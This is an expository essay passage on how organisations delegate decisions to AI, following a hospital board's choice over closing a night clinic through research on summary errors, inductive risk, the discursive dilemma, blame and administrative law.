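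In Aghion and Tirole's model, an organisation should always overload its superiors somewhat. A superior with time to spare will interfere, and a subordinate who expects interference has less reason to do research. If she is too busy to interfere, he can believe that his work will count. Aghion and Tirole add that promising to spend her spare time playing golf wouldn't have the same effect, because nobody would believe she would keep the promise.

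A language model doesn't get discouraged when a board overrules it, so there is no need to overload the board to protect the system from being overruled. But people still supply the system with files, correct its drafts and know things that aren't in the files. If the hospital adopts whatever the system recommends, the head nurse has little reason to spend a weekend working out which patients would have nowhere to go.

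*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) extends the economics of delegation to AI. In its model, a principal gives a decision either to a human agent or to an AI system. The AI's choice is closer to what she wants. The human will learn how the options would turn out only if he thinks the effort is worthwhile. When she needs that effort, she becomes more likely to give him the decision, invests less in making the AI reliable, and may adopt a biased AI.

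A hospital would have trouble explaining to patients why it had deliberately bought a worse system to keep its staff attentive. It might do better to pay the head nurse for her weekend work and give the board her report under her own name. The model is still a useful warning against judging a system only by its accuracy. Even with a more accurate system, the hospital can end up with less information if people stop collecting what the system lacks.

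The result is theoretical, and Athey and colleagues don't measure how much effort real employees withdraw. They also assume that people make an effort only when they benefit from it. Many nurses would spend the weekend on the report anyway, at least until the board had ignored a few of their reports.

### How doubts get lost

Suppose an analyst finds from a clinic's records that it sees about six patients a night, but the records leave out everyone who telephoned and was told to wait until morning. She gives the finance director the figure without mentioning the omission, and he uses it in his costings. When the figure reaches the board, it is treated as fact, and nobody at the meeting knows that the records left out those callers.

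March and Simon (1993), in *Organizations*, first published in 1958, call this *uncertainty absorption*: somebody draws conclusions from evidence and passes on only the conclusions. Recipients can't easily judge whether the conclusions are right, and mostly have to rely on their trust in the source. Whoever absorbed the uncertainty therefore gains influence over what happens next. An organisation couldn't function without some of this, because otherwise everybody would have to read all 900 pages.

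Hill's theory concerns *qualification attrition*, the loss or weakening of qualifications as material passes from stage to stage. A *qualification* here is an assumption, uncertainty, dependency, source or dissent on which the strength of a conclusion depends. In his example, analysts conclude with only moderate confidence that Option A performs best if demand stays above a certain level and a particular supplier remains available. The executives read that the analysis identified Option A as optimal, though each person who shortened the text may have done so reasonably.

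Hill calls the result a *formation-authorisation gap*, the difference between the grounds a commitment needs and those the authoriser can reach, understand and challenge. The clinic's board has such a gap if the case for closure depends on the missing telephone calls and no member could find that out.

Attrition is different from shortening, because a single page can keep the three conditions that matter and a 200-page report can bury them. The gap in the board's knowledge is also a separate problem from the opacity of AI systems. Somebody may delete the caveats from an explainable system's careful analysis, and a board may be reasonably well informed about an opaque system's output if it has good test results and a clear list of the system's limits.

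Small losses at each hand-off add up quickly. Suppose the case for closure has five important qualifications and passes through four hand-offs, say from the analyst to the AI system, then to a manager, the chief executive's office and the board. If each qualification has a 90% chance of surviving each hand-off, any one of them reaches the board about 66% of the time. If the losses are independent, all five reach it only about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12).

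Independence is a strong assumption, because an editor who cuts a paragraph headed "Limitations" removes every qualification in it at once. If the five qualifications were always kept or cut together, all five would remain 66% of the time and none would remain otherwise. Someone who knows the subject may also restore a missing caveat.

By the same arithmetic, AI could preserve more qualifications than a chain of people does. A system that reads the original files and writes directly for the board replaces four hand-offs with one. Even if each qualification had only an 80% chance of surviving that hand-off, all five would reach the board about 33% of the time, nearly three times as often as through the longer human chain. The advantage disappears if managers and assistants each run the system's summary through another system before passing it on.

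### Hill's propositions

Hill sets out four propositions for other researchers to test:

1. More qualification attrition produces a larger formation-authorisation gap, even when every contributor is competent.
2. A larger gap makes it more likely that an organisation will act on inadequate grounds, even if the task, the quality of the analysis and people's reliance on each contribution stay the same.
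3. When a situation is ambiguous, a challenge from an independent source preserves more qualifications than several further outputs from the same premises. The challenge must bring up something that would otherwise have been lost, and the authoriser must be able to see it when deciding.
4. Narrowing the gap, while leaving the authoriser able to intervene, does more for accountability than adding another human signature.

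He has tested none of them, and the paper contains no new data, but he does explain what would count against them. For example, the fourth would be in doubt if a bare signature led to equally good results for accountability. If attrition and the gap explain nothing beyond what the quality of the analysis and of the decision process already explains, he says his theory should be treated as a synthesis of existing ideas.

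The second proposition looks close to true by definition. Hill defines the gap by the grounds a well-supported commitment needs, so a board with a large gap lacks some of those grounds and naturally runs a greater risk of acting without them. He says the risk is a possible consequence of the gap, not part of its definition. An experiment could separate the two by measuring the gap first and then seeing whether people with larger gaps more often approve proposals they ought to reject. Hill suggests a similar experiment, in which everyone gets the same analysis but only some people's papers keep the qualifications.

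He also wants researchers to compare successive drafts, record which qualifications each one keeps, and ask authorisers to name the main grounds for what they approved. They should do the same in organisations that don't use AI, because attrition began long before AI.

Researchers carrying out such a study must decide which qualifications matter before they can count losses, and that decision depends on what they value. The missing telephone calls matter much more to a member who cares about everyone who needed help at night than to one interested only in the cost of the patients the clinic treated. Hill recommends fixing the criteria before looking at the results and involving the people affected where relevant. This should prevent researchers from adjusting the criteria to suit their findings, but it can't make the choice of criteria neutral.

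### Would the board be better off with all the details?

Hill recognises that a paper that kept every qualification would be impossible to use. A shorter paper may also sometimes lead readers to think more independently.

According to *Hierarchical reporting aggregation and information cascades* (2006), passing up only an overall recommendation can discourage a *cascade*, in which people go along with those before them and ignore their own knowledge. Without the details, people higher up face more uncertainty, so they become more willing to rely on their own views and pass them on. At the hospital, a bare "we suggest closure" might start an argument that a persuasive six-page case would have prevented. This can help only if members know something beyond what they read in the board papers, for example from visiting the clinic at night.

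*Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020), a theoretical paper, concludes that people with limited mental resources tend to ignore whole possibilities when information is noisy. Summarising several signals into one lets them process more and ignore less. A board given 900 pages of records might never consider opening only at weekends, although dozens of letters proposed it, but a good summary could put the idea in one line.

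Both arguments concern how much information people receive. Neither addresses an omission that favours one side, which a reader of the summary can't detect.

### What studies of AI summaries have found

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, looked for something very like Hill's example by comparing 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. If a study reported that a drug helped the patients in a trial, a summary might state that the drug helps patients. Other summaries turned a finding into advice. Three of the models, including the version of ChatGPT then in wide use, drew broader conclusions than the original texts in 26% to 73% of cases. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in human-written ones.

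Asking the models for accuracy didn't help, and seems to have made overgeneralisation more common. Newer models in the sample tended to do worse than older ones. Companies have since replaced these models, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems, but the errors are still worth knowing about because they read naturally. A change from "helped" to "helps" is much harder to notice than an invented statistic, which a reader can look for in the source.

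In a pilot it reported in 2025, the UK Home Office used AI to summarise the transcripts of asylum interviews for the officials who decide the claims. The summaries saved the officials an average of 23 minutes per case. The Home Office removed 9% of the summaries from the pilot because they were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript, and fewer than half of the users surveyed said the tool had given them the correct information.

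The 9% mixes two different faults. A summary with no references may be accurate, though an official would have to reread the transcript to find out. The figure also includes only the faults that somebody noticed. Suppose an applicant says in his interview that he was arrested "in March, I think", and the summary gives the date as March. If a police document later gives a date in April, he may appear to have lied. His claim could be refused because the summary left out "I think", even though every word in the summary has a basis in the transcript.

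Results are better when developers tune a system to one narrow job. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*, Asgari and colleagues (2025) had clinicians check notes that a language model had written from transcripts of medical consultations. About 1.5% of the sentences in the notes had no support in the transcript, and the notes wrongly omitted about 3.5% of the sentences in the transcripts. The clinicians considered a larger share of the unsupported sentences serious than of the omissions. The researchers published the errors in detail, but some of them worked for a company that makes such tools, which is a reason to want an outside check.

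Those low rates are encouraging, but a consultation has an agreed purpose and a standard form of record, so doctors know that a note must include allergies. There is no such standard for a summary about closing a clinic. An older trial by Australia's financial regulator tested a more similar task, summarising submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. Reviewers gave the human summaries 81% of the available marks and the machine's 47%. The regulator used Llama 2, a 2023 model that is now long out of date, so the trial mainly shows how early systems performed.

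Machine synthesis often omits sources, along with other qualifications. In 2025, journalists working with the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC assessed about 3,000 answers from popular AI assistants to questions about the news. They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems, at 31%, were more common than major accuracy problems, at 20%. The journalists tested free consumer products, and answering questions is different from summarising a supplied file, so these rates may not apply to AI-prepared recommendations. But an authoriser needs to know where a claim came from to challenge it, even if the claim is true.

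All of these studies look at a single step from a source to a machine's text. They don't follow a caveat from the first analysis to the final vote, so they can't confirm Hill's theory about the whole chain.

### Who decides that closure is "safe"?

Even if every caveat reaches the board, the person or system writing the summary still has to choose its words. "Closure is safe" and "the safety of closure is uncertain" could both describe the same evidence.

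The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't avoid such choices, because evidence never completely proves a hypothesis. A scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, people should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call this the *argument from inductive risk*, where inductive risk is the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

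Suppose the evidence gives an 80% probability that closing the clinic would cause no serious harm to patients. Wrongly withholding the word "safe" may leave the hospital paying for a clinic it could have closed. Count that loss as 1, and let wrongly calling closure safe be *k* times as bad. The expected loss is then 0.2 × *k* from using the word and 0.8 × 1 from withholding it. In general, the word is justified when the probability of safety is above *k*/(*k* + 1).

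If wrongly calling closure safe is 3 times as bad as the opposite mistake, the threshold is 75% and the writer should call it safe. If it is 9 times as bad, the threshold is 90% and the writer should not. Two writers who used these different ratios could have the same evidence and agree on the probability. They would disagree about how bad harm to a patient is compared with wasting the hospital's money, which the board was supposed to decide.

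An AI system can write "safe" without having calculated any threshold. Its training has given it some tendency to use the word at one level of evidence and avoid it at another, and the board has probably never seen that tendency described. Members who read that closure is safe, and vote accordingly, have accepted a value judgement that looked like a statement of fact.

Heather Douglas extended the argument in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), pointing out that scientists face the same risk well before they reach a conclusion. In one of her examples, pathologists looked at the same liver slides from rats exposed to dioxin and disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Counting the doubtful slides as tumours makes dioxin look more dangerous than leaving them out does. A pathologist who can't be certain either way has some reason to consider which error would be worse.

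The clinic's records must contain hundreds of doubtful cases of this kind. A nurse may have written "chest pain, settled, sent home" about a patient who came in at two in the morning, and somebody has to classify the visit as urgent or not. If the AI system goes through ten years of such notes, it will have made that classification many times before it starts writing the summary.

Douglas holds that people may use their values to help decide how much evidence is enough, but not as evidence. For example, a member who wants to save money should not treat that wish as evidence that patients will be fine.

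### Reporting the probability instead

Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists should report how probable hypotheses are, rather than accept or reject them, and leave the choice to the people who will act. He considered a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. People would want to be more certain that it was safe before giving it to children than before giving it to animals, so no single threshold of certainty could suit every use.

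This reply is attractive in the hospital case. The summary would give the probability of safety as 80% and avoid the word "safe", and the board would decide whether 80% was enough. The National Academies' *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994), which discusses how the US Environmental Protection Agency handles uncertainty, draws roughly the same line. It separates the intellectual problem of not knowing the truth from the practical problem of assessing and dealing with a risk anyway.

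*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes a similar separation for organisations that use AI. One part combines signals from human experts, quantitative models, market observations and AI systems into probabilities, and another uses these to determine how much authority the AI should have. The separation makes it easier to find the point where an organisation chose to trust a machine, though people still have to choose which signals to feed in.

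Rudner had anticipated the reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 80% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 80%, and must have judged the evidence for that number to be strong enough. Jeffrey's defenders can answer that being 80% confident is different from accepting a claim about one's confidence. This is plausible for a person's state of mind, but it helps less with a board paper, because an analyst has to write down a number that could be badly wrong and that people will act on.

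Gregor Betz's *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013) proposes a way to avoid this. It argues that advisers who can't defend an exact figure should hedge, by giving a range or stating only what the evidence rules out. They can keep weakening the claim until nobody could reasonably doubt it. The chance of error is then so small that advisers no longer need to weigh the consequences of being wrong, just as people don't weigh them before relying on undisputed everyday facts.

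Suppose the analyst can't support exactly 80% but is sure that the probability lies between 78% and 85%. A board with a threshold of 75% can still close the clinic, and a board with a threshold of 90% should still keep it open, so neither needs a more exact figure. If the analyst can only support a range of 60% to 95%, both thresholds fall inside it. The analyst has still left the value judgment to the board, but members now have to decide what to do when the evidence doesn't settle whether their standard is met. They might pay for better data, or close the clinic for a trial period. This seems the right outcome, even if the board takes longer to decide.

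### How much of the separation survives

Jeffrey's and Betz's replies work well against the danger that an adviser's choice of words will decide how much risk is acceptable. They work less well against the choices an analyst makes before producing the number. A perfectly hedged estimate of the *average* extra journey can leave out the families for whom the journey would take an hour, and hedging doesn't settle whether to report the average or the worst case. Douglas's doubtful records pose a similar problem. An analyst could give one result with the doubtful visits counted as urgent and another without them, but she can't do this for every such choice without giving the board something like 900 pages again.

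Putting a probability into words can also require a value judgement. Katie Steele argued in 2012 that scientific advisers often have to fit their beliefs into a fixed set of categories, and that the consequences of error matter when they choose a category. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for instance, uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" for at least 90%. An adviser who thinks the probability is around 89% has to decide which phrase would mislead people more harmfully. A hospital can reduce this problem by printing the numbers.

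A language model can write "80%" without having calculated anything, so a board would be wrong to treat the figure as Jeffrey's kind of probability. The board should ask whether events the system previously rated 80% likely happened about 80% of the time. For hospital closures, there may be too few past cases to tell. A human analyst would often have the same difficulty, but she could tell the board that she was guessing.

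A hedge can be lost like any other qualification. If the range has a 90% chance of being kept at each of four hand-offs, the board will instead read a single figure or the word "safe" about a third of the time. Betz's advice therefore depends on somebody keeping the hedge attached to the recommendation until the meeting, perhaps in a decision file.

The board can keep machine synthesis mostly separate from human authorisation by setting its standard early. Suppose its members decide in February, before the system has processed any evidence, that they will close the clinic only if the probability of no serious harm is at least 90%. They also ask for separate figures for families without cars. In March, the summary gives a probability of 80%. The vote takes two minutes and follows directly from that figure, so an observer might conclude that the machine made the decision. But if someone in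 finance asks why the hospital is still paying for the clinic, any member who took part in February can explain why 80% wasn't enough.

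## Who owns the reasons when a group or an organisation decides

If a board agrees on its standard before it sees the evidence, every member can give the public the same reason for the decision. Many boards don't do this, and their members can vote the same way for different reasons. An analyst, a software vendor, a finance director and a chief executive may also have shaped the choice before the vote.

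### Many hands

So many officials contribute in so many ways to a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) called this *the problem of many hands*. He rejected the usual responses, which are to blame whoever is at the top or to blame everyone together. He preferred to ask whether each person helped to cause the outcome, and whether she acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

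Thompson (2017) argues in *Designing Responsibility* that three common excuses fail this test. The analyst who produced the summary for the night clinic can't excuse herself by saying that somebody else would have done it if she hadn't, because that person could say the same and then nobody would be responsible. A chief executive who didn't know that the summary had dropped the weekend-only proposal has no excuse if he should have known that summaries tend to drop such things. A board member who says she had no choice usually means that other people set her options. She is still responsible for picking one, though anyone judging her should ask what alternatives she really had.

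Thompson concedes that this method has a limit. The harm from a great disaster can exceed what the individuals could fairly be blamed for, even when all their faults are added together.

The hospital could avoid the search by naming one "decision owner" at the top of each board paper. The night nurse would then know whom to blame, but that person might not have made the judgment she objects to. If the paper names the chair, the chair may be in the same position as Walton's recruiter, who signed off on a shortlist without judging the criterion behind it.

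*Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) proves that a decision procedure avoids responsibility gaps if and only if it is an *elected dictatorship*. In such a procedure, however it unfolds, there comes a point where one person alone can settle the outcome, though it need not always be the same person. The theorem gives an organisation some reason to put one person in charge of each decision. But it concerns the power to settle an outcome, which a person can have without any reasons of her own if she signs whatever the system recommends.

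### A majority for closure and against every reason

Suppose the hospital's board has three members, who are considering two reasons to close the night clinic. The clinic may be unsafe, because a single doctor covers it all night, and the money spent on it might treat far more patients by day. All three agree that either reason would be enough to close the clinic, and that it should stay open if neither is true.

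| | The clinic is unsafe | The clinic costs too much | Close it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Yes | No | Yes |
| Member B | No | Yes | Yes |
| Member C | No | No | No |
| Majority | No, 1–2 | No, 1–2 | Yes, 2–1 |

A board can vote to close a clinic after rejecting every claim that could justify closing it, even though each member's views are consistent. This is the *discursive dilemma*. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2004) describes it as one case of a more general theorem that List and Pettit had proved two years earlier. The theorem shows that when three or more people vote on connected claims, no procedure can at once accept every combination of opinions, count everyone equally, treat every claim by the same rule, always reach a verdict and never produce contradictory verdicts.

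Suppose an AI system drafts the minutes from the board papers and the result of the vote. If it writes that the board found the clinic unsafe, two of the three members will disagree, and if it writes that the board found the clinic too expensive, a different two will. Citing both reasons is worse, because no member accepts both. Any of these drafts would look competent, and a human secretary could easily make the same mistake. Accurate minutes would record that one member voted for closure because of safety, that another did so because of cost, and that the board adopted neither reason, but nobody can write them unless the members have said why they voted.

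If each member of a three-member board is equally likely to accept or reject each reason, 6 of the 64 possible combinations of opinion, or about 9%, produce the dilemma. *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* (List, 2006) reports that, on the same assumption, the share rises towards 25% as the group grows. The share can be much higher under other assumptions. If every member of a very large board has a 40% chance of accepting each reason, and judges the two independently, about 64% will accept at least one. The board will then almost certainly vote for closure while rejecting both reasons. These figures are calculated from assumed opinions, and List doesn't claim that they show how often real committees face the dilemma.

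Philip Pettit has also argued that a group can be morally responsible for an outcome when none of its members is, which he calls the problem of "no hands". Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, think such conclusions are drawn too quickly. The example of the clinic's board supports their caution. Members A and B both voted for closure, and each can defend her own reason to the nurse, but neither can honestly offer it as the board's.

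### Voting on reasons or on the outcome

The board could vote only on closure and leave the reasons private, which List calls the *conclusion-based procedure*. Or it could vote on each reason and let those votes decide the outcome, which is the *premise-based procedure*. Given the opinions in the table, the clinic closes under the conclusion-based procedure and stays open under the premise-based one.

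Keeping reasons private lets people who disagree deeply act together. In List's example, every member of a legislature wants to protect a natural habitat, but some value it for religious reasons and others for scientific or economic ones. A law declaring the place sacred might offend members who would otherwise have voted to protect it. But if the reasons stay private, the legislature has no agreed reason to give anyone who objects. The hospital would likewise have no agreed reason to give the nurse, and she couldn't later hold the board to its reasoning, for example by asking why a maternity unit that costs just as much per patient should stay open.

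Voting on reasons gives her an answer and something to hold the board to. But it also keeps the clinic open when two of the three members want to close it, and those two can change the result by misreporting their views. If member B pretends to think the clinic unsafe, that reason passes 2–1 and the clinic closes. If A and B both vote for every reason that favours closure, the minutes will show majorities for two reasons that have only one sincere supporter each. List cites a proof from his work with Franz Dietrich that members who care mainly about the outcome always have an incentive to misreport in this way. If they all do, the two procedures produce the same result. Open discussion may discourage this, because a member who argues for a reason she doesn't believe risks exposure, but List leaves open how well it works.

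Neither procedure is always more accurate. Suppose the clinic is safe and affordable, and each member has a 65% chance of judging each question correctly. Each member then has only about a 42% chance (0.65²) of rejecting both reasons for closure, so most members of a large board would wrongly favour closure. A vote on each reason would almost certainly get both right and keep the clinic open. But suppose the clinic is dangerous, and most members recognise this but disagree about the cause. Some blame the staffing, others the equipment and others the building. A vote on each cause could reject all three, while a vote on closure would correctly close the clinic.

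These results assume a large group whose members judge independently. Board members who have all read the same six-page summary probably do not judge independently, since one misleading sentence could push all of them the same way.

When any one reason is enough for closure, members who vote on the reasons will close fewer clinics by mistake, but keep more open by mistake, than if they vote on closure directly. A hospital that finds closure hard to reverse may therefore prefer voting on reasons. Otherwise, the members could write down their reasons, vote on closure and publish how they divided. The nurse would then get a true account of their reasons, though not a single rationale.

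### Owning a case and owning a policy

A board can spend two hours debating the closure of a clinic, but nobody can do that for each of 20,000 telephone calls a year. Suppose that after the closure the hospital uses software to sort night callers and either send an ambulance, arrange for a nurse to ring back or book a morning appointment. *Case ownership* means holding the reasons for one decision as one's own. *Policy ownership* means holding as one's own the reasons for a rule that a system applies automatically to many decisions. The hospital's medical director could own the policy on night calls without hearing any of the calls.

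The director would first need to justify the objective, since software designed to miss as few emergencies as possible will treat callers differently from software designed to reduce the nurses' workload. She would also need to justify the thresholds. Suppose a nurse rings back whenever the chance of an emergency is above 2%. If missed emergencies and unnecessary calls are the only harms considered, that threshold implies that a missed emergency is 49 times as bad as an unnecessary call. The director may never have thought in those terms, but she has approved that ratio and should be able to say why it isn't 20 or 200.

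She must also be able to explain the exceptions, such as sending every call about a baby straight to a nurse. Finally, she must monitor the software. If it gives dangerous advice to one caller in 200, that is 100 people a year. The director should know this figure, how it compares with the nurses' own record, and how high it would have to rise before she switched the software off.

Thompson's standard for negligence suits a policy owner well. He expects an executive to realise that certain kinds of mistake are likely and to take reasonable precautions, but not to foresee a particular subordinate's mistake. He also proposes that named overseers watch how an organisation works and change it, or recommend changes, before it fails. He admits that overseers need to be both independent and well informed, and that these requirements conflict because the people who know most about an organisation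 have often learned it from friends inside. The director who chose the software knows a lot about it but may be slow to notice that it was a poor choice, so somebody else should probably count the errors.

A good policy doesn't justify every decision made under it, because the director's reasons cover only the kinds of calls she considered or tested. If a caller mentions surgery last week and the software has no question about surgery, a person needs to judge that call and own the reasons for the result. The same applies when a mistake would be grave and hard to undo, when a caller disputes the advice by pointing to something the rule ignores, or when the answer depends on a value judgment that the policy left open. A minor mistake, such as a reminder sent on the wrong day, doesn't need a separate owner.

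Software may not recognise an unusual case, so callers also need a way to bypass it and reach a person. The hospital must give whoever takes over the case the time and authority to depart from the policy, or that person will be there only to take the blame.

### Blame for the nearest person

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when a highly automated system fails, the blame can fall on the nearest operator, who had little control over what happened. Elish calls this a *moral crumple zone*. While a car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the driver, the operator here absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology.

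One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot, which could not work without them, handed control to the pilots. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds later. One pilot had pulled his stick back while the other pushed forward, and neither could tell from the controls what the other was doing. The stall warning stopped when the plane's angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading, and it started again whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. Airbus already knew the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them on this model.

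The official investigators listed several causes, including poor training and the way the system gave feedback, but American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Elish doesn't deny that the pilots made serious errors, but she objects that the rules made it difficult to blame anything else. Under the certification standards, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the human pilot the specified time to take over. If the handover itself fails, the pilot is therefore the only part of the system that can officially have malfunctioned.

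Some accidents with machines don't produce a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s the Therac-25 radiation-therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed a computer error. Elish suggests the press did so partly because months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer before the story became public. She chose her cases to illustrate an idea about public blame, so they can't show how often moral crumple zones occur or whom a court would hold liable.

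The pattern could easily recur in hospitals. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which compares AI failures with earlier technological disasters, describes a medical chatbot that recommends medicines a patient shouldn't take. People then blame the nurse whose job is to check the chatbot.

Recent experiments suggest that people tend to blame the human, although earlier research found that they readily blame algorithms for errors. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (2026) reports that when a person and an AI system share moral responsibility, people shift it towards the person, even when that person is themselves. In *Don't blame me* (2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated drone through ten emergencies, while an AI system limited them to six, four, two or one of the possible responses. People with only one option held the AI and its developer no more responsible than people with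 six did. Both papers measure opinions about responsibility, which may be quite different from how much control anyone had.

### Hiding behind the system

People with a great deal of control can also use a system to avoid giving their reasons. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2019), in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, call this *agency laundering*. On their definition, somebody launders her agency when all of the following hold:

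1. She is morally responsible for some matter.
2. She brings in a process, person or thing that helps to cause the result.
3. She presents it as having qualities such as neutrality or reliability.
4. This obscures how far she caused the result herself.
5. She therefore fails to account properly for what she is responsible for.

Their main example doesn't involve a computer. The head of a university department wants to abolish a subject but fears the anger of the people who teach it. She appoints a committee of people she knows will abolish it, and then tells everyone that the committee made the decision. In another version, any committee would abolish the subject, but she appoints one because she believes in departmental democracy. Rubel and his co-authors think she has nothing to hide in this version, because she only has to account for her choice to let a committee decide.

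The hospital's chief executive could do the same with software. Suppose he has wanted to close the clinic for years. He tries several criteria, finds that cost per patient puts closure first, and instructs the AI system to rank the options by it. Then he tells the board that an objective analysis recommends closure. If he had said that he chose the criterion, explained why, and invited the board to change it, the ranking would have been the same, but he would not have laundered his preference through it. To tell the two cases apart, the nurse would need to ask who chose the criterion and whether that person already knew which option it would put first.

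The same test separates two ways the taxi company Uber got its drivers to work longer. Its app reminded them how close they were to their earnings goals, and the company openly explained why. Rubel and colleagues don't count this as laundering, though it may be manipulative. The app also urged drivers to work when it predicted higher "surge" prices. Rubel and colleagues consider it laundering that Uber's chief executive said the market set those prices, when Uber had designed the system that defined a surge.

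Rubel and colleagues also apply the term "laundering" to negligence. In 2017, reporters found that Facebook's software let advertisers target anti-Semitic users, and the company said it had never intended this. Rubel and colleagues argue that Facebook, by pointing to the software, deflected questions about why it had supervised the software so little. The criticism is fair, but "laundering" suggests an attempt to hide something, and "negligence" may be the better word when nobody tried to hide anything.

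Both failures can occur in one decision. If the closure goes badly, the chief executive can point to the ranking, and the hospital can blame the analyst who signed the summary.

### One owner or several

The case for a single named owner rests mostly on argument. Heilbrunn (2026), in *Algorithmic governance and the diffusion of responsibility*, describes a hiring decision shaped by data scientists, recruiters, managers and compliance officers. None of them can answer for the whole decision, though each can explain part of it. He usefully distinguishes auditability, the ability to reconstruct how an organisation reached a decision, from accountability, which needs an identifiable person who can justify it. He also claims that organisations are gaining auditability while losing accountability, but his essay is not peer reviewed and offers no data to support this.

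Thompson supports naming individuals with the example of the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001, which chose not to assign individual blame. One of its co-chairs later said that a list of culprits would have destroyed the commission. Thompson understands the political calculation but thinks that a report that holds no individuals responsible is a poor guide for later officials.

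Advocates of shared responsibility reply that finding someone to blame often does not fix the cause. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Rethink Responsibility in the Age of AI* cites Boeing, which dismissed its chief executive after two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people. The safety problems continued, and in 2024 a panel blew off another 737 MAX in flight. The article recommends *narrative responsibility*, in which everyone involved works out together what led to an outcome, much as airlines convene panels to learn from automation failures without assigning blame.

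The article is advocacy supported by selected examples. Boeing's history shows that replacing one person wasn't enough, but not that a shared account would have worked better. The article states, without giving figures, that the airlines' approach has demonstrably improved safety. It also includes the caveat that leaders who control the story can use the process to obscure accountability.

None of this work tests whether decisions with one named owner rest on better reasons than decisions with several. But if people already tend to hold the human responsible, as the experiments on blame suggest, naming an owner who can't change the system would officially make her a crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for failures she couldn't control.

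The two sides are partly addressing different tasks, one being to find out what went wrong and the other to decide who must answer for a choice and who can change it. A shared review makes sense for the first, because people are more likely to admit mistakes to an inquiry that isn't looking for someone to blame. The second requires names, and there can be several if each covers a definite part. At the hospital, the analyst could own the claim that the summary is faithful to the records, the medical director the policy on night calls, and the board the criteria for closure. Thompson accepts that his own remedy involves more people, though with more precisely defined responsibilities.

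Somebody also has to own how the members' separate reasons combine into a decision, or the hospital will end up like Heilbrunn's recruiters. The chair is the natural choice. She may have no single reason for the closure to give on the board's behalf, but she can tell the nurse which member voted for it because of safety, which because of cost, and why the board counted two votes cast for different reasons as a majority.

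## What the law expects of the person who decides

The night nurse could also take her objection to a lawyer, who would probably tell her that a court won't decide whether closing the clinic was wise, because judges who review decisions mostly leave the merits to the people appointed to make them. But judges do look at how a decision was made, and some of their questions are close to hers. Legal requirements vary between countries, and between public bodies and companies, so no authoriser has to satisfy all of them.

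### Reading the evidence or a summary of it

In 1933 the US Secretary of Agriculture, Henry Wallace, set the maximum fees that agents could charge for selling livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. The agents complained that he had neither heard nor read the evidence and knew the case only from talking to his staff. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court held that the lower court should have examined this complaint, because the statute required a hearing before any such order. Chief Justice Hughes wrote that "the one who decides must hear." By this he meant that the Secretary had to consider and appraise the evidence himself, though subordinates could take it, sift it and analyse it.

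Wallace then testified that he had read parts of the transcript, which ran to more than 10,000 pages, to get the general idea. He had also read the agents' written arguments at home and discussed the proposed findings with his officials. He described the order as his own independent reaction to the officials' findings. A board member might describe a decision based on an AI summary in roughly the same way. In the second *Morgan v. United States* (1938), the Supreme Court declared the order void because the agents had never had a fair chance to see and answer the government's case against them, not because Wallace had read too little.

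The dispute reached the Court again in 1941, after the agents' lawyers had questioned Wallace at length about how he studied the record. Justice Frankfurter wrote that this should never have happened, because a judge can't be questioned that way either. American courts now rarely allow such questioning unless there is strong evidence of bad faith. So although an official must consider the evidence, a failure to do so is usually hard to prove.

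In *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend* (1986), Australia's High Court considered a decision based on an incomplete briefing. A commissioner had recommended granting land in the Northern Territory to its traditional owners. In his report, he misunderstood how the grant would affect a mining company, partly because the company had been vague about where its uranium deposit lay. The company later corrected the error in letters to the government, but the department left them out of its briefing for a new minister, who approved the grant.

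The High Court held that the minister had to consider the matter again. Chief Justice Gibbs accepted that ministers can't read everything and may rely on a departmental summary. A summary may leave out trivial facts, but if it omits a material fact that the minister is legally bound to consider, the minister has failed to consider that fact, even if he didn't know about the omission.

This is the closest any leading case comes to Hill's qualification attrition. The rule applies whether an official or a language model dropped the fact. But it covers only facts that the decision-maker is legally required to consider, and judges generally let her decide how much weight to give them. If no statute made the missing telephone calls relevant to closing a clinic, their absence from the six pages might not matter in court.

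The weekend-only proposal might have better protection. In England, a public body that consults people must conscientiously consider their replies before it decides. If the AI summary omitted a proposal that dozens of people had made, those people could argue that the board never considered it. The hospital might answer that its system had read every reply. The Court of Appeal rejected a similar argument about officials' knowledge in 2005, in a case brought by the National Association of Health Stores. It held that a minister must personally know, or be told, whatever the law requires him to take into account, and that his civil servants' knowledge doesn't count as his. A court would be unlikely to treat a machine's reading more generously.

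### Forty-three minutes for two visas

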